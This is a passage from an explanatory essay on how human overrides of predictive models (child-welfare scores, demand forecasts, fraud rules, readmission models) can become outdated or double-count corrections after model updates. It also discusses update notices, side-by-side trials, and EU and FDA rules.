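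Overrides also affected which families the county investigated. With the model's help, staff investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, the same gap of 9 percentage points as before the county introduced the model. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen them strictly by score, it would have investigated 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

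The county has since repaired the fault, which for staff was equivalent to a model update. A worker who had learned to distrust low scores for families with long histories might have continued to do so after the repair. The two papers cannot show whether this happened, because they compare decisions before and after the model was introduced, not before and after the repair.

As with the sepsis score, mistaken overrides could distort the labels here, because the authorities remove a child only after an investigation. A version trained on later records could learn from overrides, but the version in the study could not have, because its training data ended in July 2014, two years before staff saw any scores.

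How much an update matters to staff may depend on where it moves the scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. An update that changed a family's score from 9 to 11 might therefore not affect a decision, even if the change was a mistake, while one that moved the score to 19 could start an investigation.

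### Overrides that became a routine

Businesses override models much more routinely in demand forecasting. The software projects past sales patterns into the future and updates its forecasts as new sales data arrive. Planners then adjust the forecasts to account for information the software lacks, such as a competitor's price cut. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) cites a survey in which company forecasters changed an average of 67% of the software's forecasts, either by adjusting them or by averaging them with their own.

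Human adjustments to demand forecasts have a mixed record. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically made forecasts more accurate and less biased for only just over half of the products.

Fildes and Goodwin followed one company, the British subsidiary of an American drug maker, over 15 years. When they arrived in 2004, the company had been using the same forecasting system for seven years, and it kept that system until 2015. Managers believed they relied heavily on the system, but they replaced most of its forecasts with their own and spent about 80 working hours a month in meetings to do so. The overrides often made the forecasts worse.

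The managers had a good reason to override some forecasts. Sales of a new drug usually rise slowly, level off, and then fall when the patent expires and cheaper copies appear. The software could only extend trends in a straight line, so it could not predict the fall. A manager who knew when a patent expired had information that the software lacked.

But managers also overrode forecasts without such a reason. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), large cuts to forecasts improved accuracy on average, while increases, especially small ones, reduced it. Managers reacted to random ups and downs in sales as if they were meaningful, and adjusted some forecasts because colleagues wanted the line on the graph to fit past sales more smoothly.

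Some adjustments may have had little to do with demand. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), an article about four companies including a drug maker, suggests that forecasters sometimes made tiny changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjusted more of the forecasts they discussed early, before they got tired. A model trained on such adjustments would learn patterns caused by the order of the agenda rather than by demand.

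Slow feedback makes these habits harder to correct. In interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), many forecasting experts said that managers' overrides usually do more harm than good. One reason they gave is the delay between an action and its effect. If the software predicts weak demand, the marketing team may spend months preparing a campaign, and sales respond only later. A manager who raises the forecast too early may see no improvement and lower it again just as the campaign starts to work.

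The drug company's managers also had little evidence that could have changed their minds. They thought the system had made their forecasts more accurate, but had no figures to support this. They had almost no training in the software and had lost the manual long before. If people can keep making unhelpful overrides for years under one system, they may also be slow to notice when an update has made a helpful override unnecessary.

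### Counting the same thing twice

The drug company's procedure made it easy to count the same information twice. A logistics manager was supposed to produce a forecast from past sales alone, which a meeting then adjusted for news about the market. Fildes and Goodwin observed that the logistics manager sometimes included market news in the first forecast, and that people at the meeting sometimes justified an adjustment by recent sales patterns, although the software had already used those sales. The study does not show how many forecasts went wrong in this way.

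Retailers risk a similar mistake when they decide how much stock to order. They usually forecast the most likely demand, then add a safety margin so that they seldom run out. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which forecasters let the target for avoiding shortages influence their forecasts, even when researchers told them to predict only the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. In a new experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of whom were experienced forecasters, a high target increased overforecasting when there was a promotion.

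In an invented example, a shop expects to sell 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and wants a 98.5% chance of meeting all demand. If demand follows a bell curve, it needs about 43 extra units, or 143 in total. But if the forecaster has already raised the forecast to 115 because running out would be embarrassing, the ordering software adds 43 to that and orders 158, so the order allows for the same risk twice.

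Promotions are the clearest opportunity for double correction. Some forecasting software leaves out their effect, so planners have to add it, while other software includes it. A planner who switches from the first kind to the second has to stop making that adjustment. If a product normally sells 200 units and a promotion raises sales by half, the right forecast is 300. A planner who adds 50% to a forecast that already includes the promotion will predict 450.

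*Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts* tested both kinds of software in an experiment modelled on a British retailer. Business students forecast sales for a coming promotion after seeing past sales, a forecast from the software and comments from imaginary colleagues. The students knew that promotions raised sales by about 50%. Some saw forecasts that ignored the promotion and others saw forecasts that included it.

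When the forecasts ignored the promotion, the students' adjustments reduced the error by 31%, even though they raised the forecasts by an average of only 16%, much less than they should have. When the forecasts included the promotion, the students still adjusted 70% of the forecasts, and the error grew by 25%. In a version with stronger promotions, adjustments reduced the error by 47% when the software ignored the promotion. When the software included it, the error grew by 8%, which could have been chance.

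When the software's forecasts already included the promotion, the students raised them by only 1% to 3% on average, so they were mostly not correcting for the promotion a second time. They moved individual forecasts up or down, partly in response to enthusiastic comments that contained no useful information. They had nothing useful to add, yet they adjusted about as often as the students whose forecasts left the promotion out. Old habits cannot explain this, because each student saw only one kind of forecast.

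Other studies differ on whether people adjust too much or too little for promotions. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a study of a manufacturer in which managers' adjustments for promotions were often too large. They also cite an experiment in which people's forecasts for promotions were too low, and software that fully included the promotions almost eliminated the bias. An update that takes over a correction from the user can therefore work well, at least when the user has not spent years making that correction by hand.

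### A correction that depends on an old fault

A good override can depend on a fault in the software, as it did at the British retailer. The retailer's forecasting system estimated the effect of promotions, but planners often thought the estimates were too high and typically cut the forecasts by 50% to 70% during promotions.

In 24 weeks of data from six shops, 69% of these cuts brought the forecast closer to actual sales. The others increased the error so much that, on average, it was twice as large after a cut as before it. These figures are approximate because the retailer had not kept the software's original forecasts and the researchers had to reconstruct them.

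By the time of the study, planners were mainly cutting the promotional forecasts, which suggests that they had adapted to the new system. The retailer had earlier used a simpler method that extended past sales, so planners would have had to add the effect of most promotions themselves. If they had kept this habit after the switch, they would have mainly raised the forecasts. The direction of their changes does not show how long they took to adapt or how many forecasts went wrong in the meantime.

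Now suppose the vendor fixes the fault. In this invented example, a product will sell 100 units in a promotion. The old version predicts 250 and the planner cuts that by 60%, so the shop orders the right amount. The new version predicts 100, but the planner still cuts by 60%, so the shop orders 40.

So far, only the planner is wrong. But the shop sells out of its 40 units, so it records sales of 40. If the software learns from that figure, it will predict 40 for the next promotion, and a planner who cuts the forecast by 60% again will order 16. The outdated override has made the training data understate demand, and the low sales make the cut look right.

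At the drug company, a logistics manager guarded against this problem before each forecast by using records of what customers had ordered to correct the sales history for periods when a product had run out. Shops don't usually have such records, because a customer who finds an empty shelf may leave without ordering.

Similar disagreements arise over automated orders. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which store managers improved on an ordering system by allowing for things it ignored, such as the work of handling goods in the shop. If an update added handling costs to the system's calculations, managers who kept making the same override would correct for those costs twice. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a field experiment in the car industry that led researchers to suggest that companies reconsider how much freedom managers have to override such systems.

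### Corrections written into software

People can also write a correction into the software around a model, where it applies automatically. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who keep machine-learning models running in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. The engineers patched known weaknesses in their models with hand-written rules. They also retrained the models on fresh data, which they preferred to more sophisticated ways of coping with changing conditions.

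These two practices can conflict. Suppose that a bank's model scores payments for fraud from 0 to 100, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above 70. The model rates payments from new accounts 20 points too low, so an engineer adds a rule:

final score = model score + 20 if the account is new

A bank's fraud model gives a score of 40 to a payment that should score 60, so a rule adds 20 points. The bank then retrains the model on confirmed fraud cases, and the new version gives the payment 60 without the rule. If nobody removes the rule, the final score is 80, and the bank blocks an honest customer.

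The rule is like the habit of a scheduler, in the scheduling example, who never revises it. It applies the same correction for as long as it stays in the code, however many mistakes it causes. The engineers who wrote it may have moved to other jobs, and Shankar and colleagues found that knowledge of how a system works is often undocumented "tribal knowledge".

But a rule is much easier to examine than a person's habit. Before deploying a new version, the bank could run it on recent payments with and without each rule, then turn off the rules that no longer help. It should do this without deleting them, because Shankar and colleagues report that engineers sometimes respond to a faulty model by going back to an earlier version. If the bank did so after deleting the rule, payments from new accounts would again score 20 points too low.

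The bank would also have to test combinations of rules, because testing them one at a time could miss some problems. Suppose two engineers each wrote a rule for the same weakness, one adding 20 points for new accounts and the other adding 10 for customers without a payment history. If the retrained model's scores are only 15 points too low for customers in both groups, each rule helps on its own, but together they add 15 points too many.

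Instructions to a language model can be the same kind of correction. For example, a developer might tell a company's long-winded chatbot to answer in one sentence. If the next version of the model is concise anyway, the instruction may remove details that customers need. Unlike the bank's rule, an instruction has no fixed effect that the developer can subtract. The new version may also follow the instruction more strictly than the old one did, so the same words could produce a larger correction.

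Upgrades to weather models and cars' driver-assistance software could also leave people making outdated corrections. For example, a driver who has learned that a car brakes late may brake unnecessarily after an update makes it brake earlier. This example is hypothetical and shows only where the mismatch could do harm.

### Why nobody has seen the whole loop

None of these field studies follows the same people from their overrides, through retraining, to the decisions they make with the new version. The robot experiments repeated that sequence several times, and the robots improved, but the researchers could see immediately whether each task had succeeded. In the field, hotline staff often overrode scores that were too low, the drug company's managers kept making unhelpful overrides for years, and the retailer's planners made corrections that depended on a particular system. Any conclusion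 about whether retraining then made anyone's decisions worse is still an inference.

One reason is that organisations do not keep the necessary records. The retailer planned at least six weeks ahead, but it could easily retrieve only six months of final forecasts, all made one week ahead. Fildes and Goodwin cite research inside four companies where planners had noted many of their reasons for adjustments in unintelligible shorthand, and nobody had sorted any of the reasons into searchable categories. In the survey they cite, only 44% of forecasters said they checked whether their adjustments improved accuracy. At the child-protection hotline, neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not calculate the wrong scores it would have produced for earlier calls.

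An organisation could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by running the old version in the background for a few months after an update. Staff would see only the new version's suggestions, but the log would contain both versions' suggestions, the final decision and the verified outcome. The most revealing cases would be those that the old version gets wrong and the new one gets right, because anyone still in the habit of correcting the old version's errors will override the new one unnecessarily.

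Suppose there are 200 such cases, and experienced staff override the new version in 60 of them, or 30%. They override it in only 5% of the cases that both versions get right. The difference suggests an old habit, but the 200 cases may simply be harder, so that anyone would doubt the model's answer. To separate the two explanations, the organisation could give the same cases to new staff who have never used the old version. If the new staff override 12% of the suggestions, the difficulty of the cases accounts for about 24 of the 60 needless overrides, and the other 36 probably come from habits formed with the old version.

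The comparison would be fair only if new and experienced staff were otherwise similar, which they rarely are. Experienced staff may override more because they know more or are more confident. The organisation could allow for this by also comparing the two groups on cases where both versions are right. If experienced staff override more on those cases too, the old version's faults do not fully explain the difference.

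## Telling people what changed: notices, explanations, practice and rules

People who worked with an old version of a model might drop their outdated overrides sooner if someone told them what the update changed. *What Lies Beneath* (2025) notes that design guidelines encourage developers to tell users when a model's capabilities change, ideally after thorough testing. But exhaustive testing can be impractical for a model with a specialised use, so developers often release updates silently or with very little explanation.

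### Why a reliable model can still leave its users stuck

Even experts who inspect a model may be unable to see how or why an update changed its behaviour, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. The usual tools for explaining a model don't solve this, because they describe only the current version.

According to computational reliabilism, a philosophical theory, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it. On this view, users may not need to understand the change as long as tests show that the new version is reliable. Hatherley objects that reliability depends on which cases we count. A model may be more reliable than a doctor across the whole population but less reliable for patients with a particular disease, and it may not be obvious which comparison matters more.

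The same problem arises between two versions of a model. In the earlier readmission example, the old version makes 50 errors among 1,000 patients and the new version makes 20, all on patients the old version got right. The versions disagree about 70 patients, and the new version is right about 50 of those, or 71%, compared with 98% of patients overall. If all 20 new errors concern elderly patients, and the old version made no errors on elderly patients, then the old version is right every time the two disagree about an elderly patient.

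Colleagues and clinical guidelines also change their advice without explanation, so a critic might call this a double standard. Hatherley agrees that such changes cause trouble, and points out that frequent, unexplained changes to the rules on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic left doctors confused and distrustful. But a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, and one colleague affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model. This reply is weaker for guidelines, which also affect many patients and cannot answer questions. However, guideline writers usually publish their reasons, and developers could do the same.

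### Hatherley's remedies

One remedy is a "bi-factual" explanation, which compares two things that really happened. For example, it would explain why the current version diagnosed a patient with one condition when the previous version diagnosed a similar patient with another. Hatherley objects that such explanations only approximate what changed inside the model. A plausible but wrong explanation could make users overconfident, and reading it would take up more of their attention.

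Another is an "update card", a short report after each update on the model's accuracy, training data, biases and error boundary. A developer who updates a model every other day could hardly keep up with the reports. Hatherley also objects that a card describes the model in general and doesn't explain why its reasoning changed. This objection matters less for overrides, because a doctor who knows where a model fails can decide when to override it, even if she doesn't know why it fails.

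Developers can also make updates more compatible, so there is less to explain. But this usually gives up some of the improvement and, as Hatherley points out, developers can only measure compatibility if they know the right answers, which are hard to establish for a condition such as sepsis.

Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, models simple enough for users to understand may often be the best choice in high-stakes work. But even a simple model's updates can be hard to interpret. In Siddappa and colleagues' emergency-department study, anyone could have read the linear model's weights, but a doctor would have struggled to tell from them that the update would drop from the list most of the admitted patients who had no tests.

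### What a brief announcement does

The simplest notice just announces a new version. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested such a message with 300 people, who identified either animals or geometric shapes with the help of a simulated AI. Some items were familiar, such as a cat or a triangle, but others were obscure or invented, so participants could not tell whether the AI was right about those.

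The AI was correct on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, an announcement that the model had a technical upgrade, or no message. The upgrade message worked best, leaving trust higher than at the start of the experiment, although the AI was no more accurate than it had been then. Trust was about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than among people who saw no message.

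In this case the AI had improved since the previous ten items. But the message included no details, and a developer could send the same one after an update that introduced new errors. The message could then make people trust the model more just when they should be checking it.

Participants also used the AI's answers on items they could check to judge its answers on items they couldn't. If the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly, their odds of agreeing with it about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. A doctor might likewise test an updated model by watching how it handles cases she knows well. If its new errors are in cases she finds hard to judge, this test will give her false confidence.

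### Showing people the old and new behaviour

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if an update has helped. They recruited 308 online participants and analysed the results of 280. Each participant watched a simulated agent move around a grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step it took. Participants corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed a replacement agent, the one from a ready-made set that most closely matched their corrections.

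This happened five times. One group received only a text notice, and the new agent automatically replaced the old one. The researchers warned the others that an update could make the agent worse, showed them the old and new agents side by side, and let them choose which to keep. Some saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

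A choice counted as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score across 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The corrected board was mainly useful for judging performance on that same board. When the update was an improvement, people who saw the corrected board picked the better agent for that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

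People nevertheless found the corrected board more informative about how their feedback had changed the agent. They rated it 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.55 for the board with the largest difference.

A vendor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose doctors complain that a readmission model fails on young patients, and the vendor demonstrates the repaired version only on young patients. The doctors will be pleased that their complaints led to a repair, but they won't see the new errors on elderly patients.

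When shown the largest difference, people still accepted more than a quarter of the harmful updates. Showing one extreme example can also make a good update look like a failure, for instance if the update is much worse on that board but slightly better on 17 others and better on average. To find the board with the largest difference, the researchers had to know how well both agents scored on every board. A hospital would need cases with verified outcomes to do the same.

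### When the explanation changes but the advice does not

Many models show reasons for their predictions, and an update can change the reasons without changing the prediction. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports three experiments on this, one about poisonous mushrooms, with 361 valid participants, and two about loan defaults, with 394 and 412. Participants made 15 decisions with one version of a model, were told it had been updated, and then made 15 more with the new version. With each prediction, they saw the two features that had contributed most to it. Within each experiment, everyone received the same predictions after the update, but the explanations changed by different amounts, from not at all to almost entirely.

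The changes in the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model's advice, but they did affect people's trust in the loan model and their satisfaction with it. Both rose when the explanations switched from features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income, and fell when the switch went the other way.

Among participants who understood the old version best, those who noticed a larger change in the explanations were more likely to think the model had become more accurate. They had little basis for this, because nobody told them which predictions were right.

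The experiments cannot show whether better explanations would help people override the right cases, because every group got the same advice from the model. But they suggest that developers shouldn't take users' satisfaction as evidence that users have changed their habits.

People who never understood a model's old reasoning will find it hard to follow a notice describing how that reasoning changed. In the mushroom experiment, only 98 of the 361 people correctly answered all three questions about how the old version worked, although the researchers had built its 15 examples around three simple patterns.

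### Reading about a model and practising with it

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of preparing people to work with an AI. Sixty people each flew a simulated aircraft and searched for targets and weapons with an AI that flew another. One group read a six-page document about the AI, another had a practice round with it, and a third did neither. The experiment didn't include an update to the AI, so it is more relevant to newcomers than to people with habits from an earlier version.

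Average scores were nearly the same, at 1,287 points for readers, 1,295 for people who had practised and 1,275 for the unprepared. Preparation mainly helped people find a good strategy sooner, which was to give the AI the dangerous job of identifying weapons because its aircraft was harder to damage. The unprepared group also moved towards this strategy in later rounds.

Readers adopted the strategy fastest, but many followed it so cautiously that they missed the chance of a high score. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to experiment, but they understood less about how the AI chose its targets, and they reported more effort and frustration.

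Participants said it helped to know how the AI made decisions and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found the formulas in the document too complex to use. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured training and free exploration.

The unprepared group could catch up within four rounds of four minutes because they saw immediately what the AI did. The doctor with the readmission model gets feedback much more slowly, so early information should help her more.

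### What a useful notice would contain

None of these experiments tested a notice that tells experienced users which overrides to stop, but their results suggest what it should contain. In this invented example, a hospital has compared both versions of a readmission model with doctors who made predictions on their own:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Old version right | New version right | Doctors alone right |
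|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 with low blood pressure | 10% | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Over 75 | 20% | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 96% | 97% | 80% |

A notice that gave only the average would report that accuracy had risen from 93% to 95.4%, but the first row shows which override to stop. A doctor who relied on her own judgement for these younger patients used to do better than the model. If she continues, she will make 15 more mistakes per 100 of these patients than if she accepted its predictions.

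The second row is easier to misread. The new version is worse than the old one for patients over 75 but still better than doctors alone. If the notice only warned that accuracy had fallen for these patients, doctors might override the model too often. The notice should tell them to override only when they have specific information that the model lacks, such as that a patient has stopped taking a prescribed medicine.

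The last column matters because a doctor needs to know how the new version compares with her own judgement, as well as with the old version.

A notice like this works only if the changes fall into groups that people can recognise. In Srivastava and colleagues' credit test, different retrainings broke different cases, so a notice describing those cases might have been too complicated to use. Changes in small groups are also hard to measure. If the new version is right about 45 of 50 test patients, its true accuracy for such patients could easily be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and a developer who checks dozens of small groups will find some that, by chance, seem to have got worse.

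The hospital could add practice cases from its stored records. A doctor who would need about 23 weeks to see 45 relevant patients could work through 45 cases in an afternoon and learn the right answer to each immediately.

The practice set should include cases that the update fixed, cases it broke and cases it left unchanged. But the set would then contain far more new errors than the user will see at work. If the model were wrong on half of the practice cases for patients over 75, she might conclude that it is wrong about half of all such patients, when the true figure is 10%. The trainer should therefore tell her the real error rates.

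### Running both versions side by side

For a while after an update, the hospital could also show doctors both versions' predictions. Doctors would then see what had changed in the cases they are deciding, including changes the developer had not found in advance.

Showing doctors the old prediction alongside the new one would also take time. In the example with 1,000 patients, the two versions give different predictions for 70. If a doctor spends three extra minutes on each of these patients, that adds three and a half hours of work. The hospital could limit the extra work by showing the old prediction only when it differs from the new one.

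The extra work helps only if doctors resolve more than 71% of the disagreements correctly, because they could get 71% right by always choosing the new version. A doctor who knew that the new errors all concerned elderly patients could get every case right by following the old version for them and the new version for everyone else. Without that information, she might do worse than if she had never seen the old prediction. Hatherley warns that users facing such conflicts may defer to the newer version out of mental exhaustion.

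Visible conflict may still help by making people more vigilant, as the conflicting maps seem to have done in Narayanan and Feigh's experiment.

A side-by-side trial also gives no warning when both versions make the same mistake. If the hospital updated the model because its records software had changed, the old version may no longer work properly. Running the old version in the background avoids the extra work for doctors and still provides data on their habits, but it doesn't help them with the patient they are treating.

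### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and medicine, to make human oversight possible. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

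A doctor with an outdated mental model of the system arguably doesn't understand its limitations, so Article 14 could support a duty to tell her about new errors. But Article 14 doesn't mention updates or require developers to compare a new version with the old one. Article 13 does require the instructions for use to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the developer planned in advance, but a developer could do that without telling users which overrides to stop.

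Article 15 requires the instructions to state the system's level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system whose bias against one group of applicants can grow if the developer retrains it on its own output.

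This rule addresses the data route to harm, but it may not cover all of it, because it refers to biased outputs and a mistaken override is a person's error. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if a vendor retrains it once a year and then releases a fixed version. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions more generally. Article 15 does not address the mismatch route, in which the model improves but people's overrides no longer fit it.

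The Act entered into force in August 2024, and all of its rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law whose text dates from June 2026, explains that late technical standards and national arrangements have made compliance harder than expected. It also softens organisations' general duty to train staff, from ensuring that staff know enough about AI to taking measures to support that knowledge.

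### What the US regulator asks for

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future updates in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new authorisation for it. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

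The guidance recommends that manufacturers tell users that a device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed and how the device now performs. These recommendations apply only to software that counts as a medical device.

The guidance also asks the manufacturer to compare the modified device with the original in its assessment for the FDA. Breaking that comparison down by type of patient would give the manufacturer much of what it needs for the notice described above. But the guidance doesn't ask manufacturers to tell doctors which cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, or to check whether doctors have stopped making corrections the update made unnecessary.
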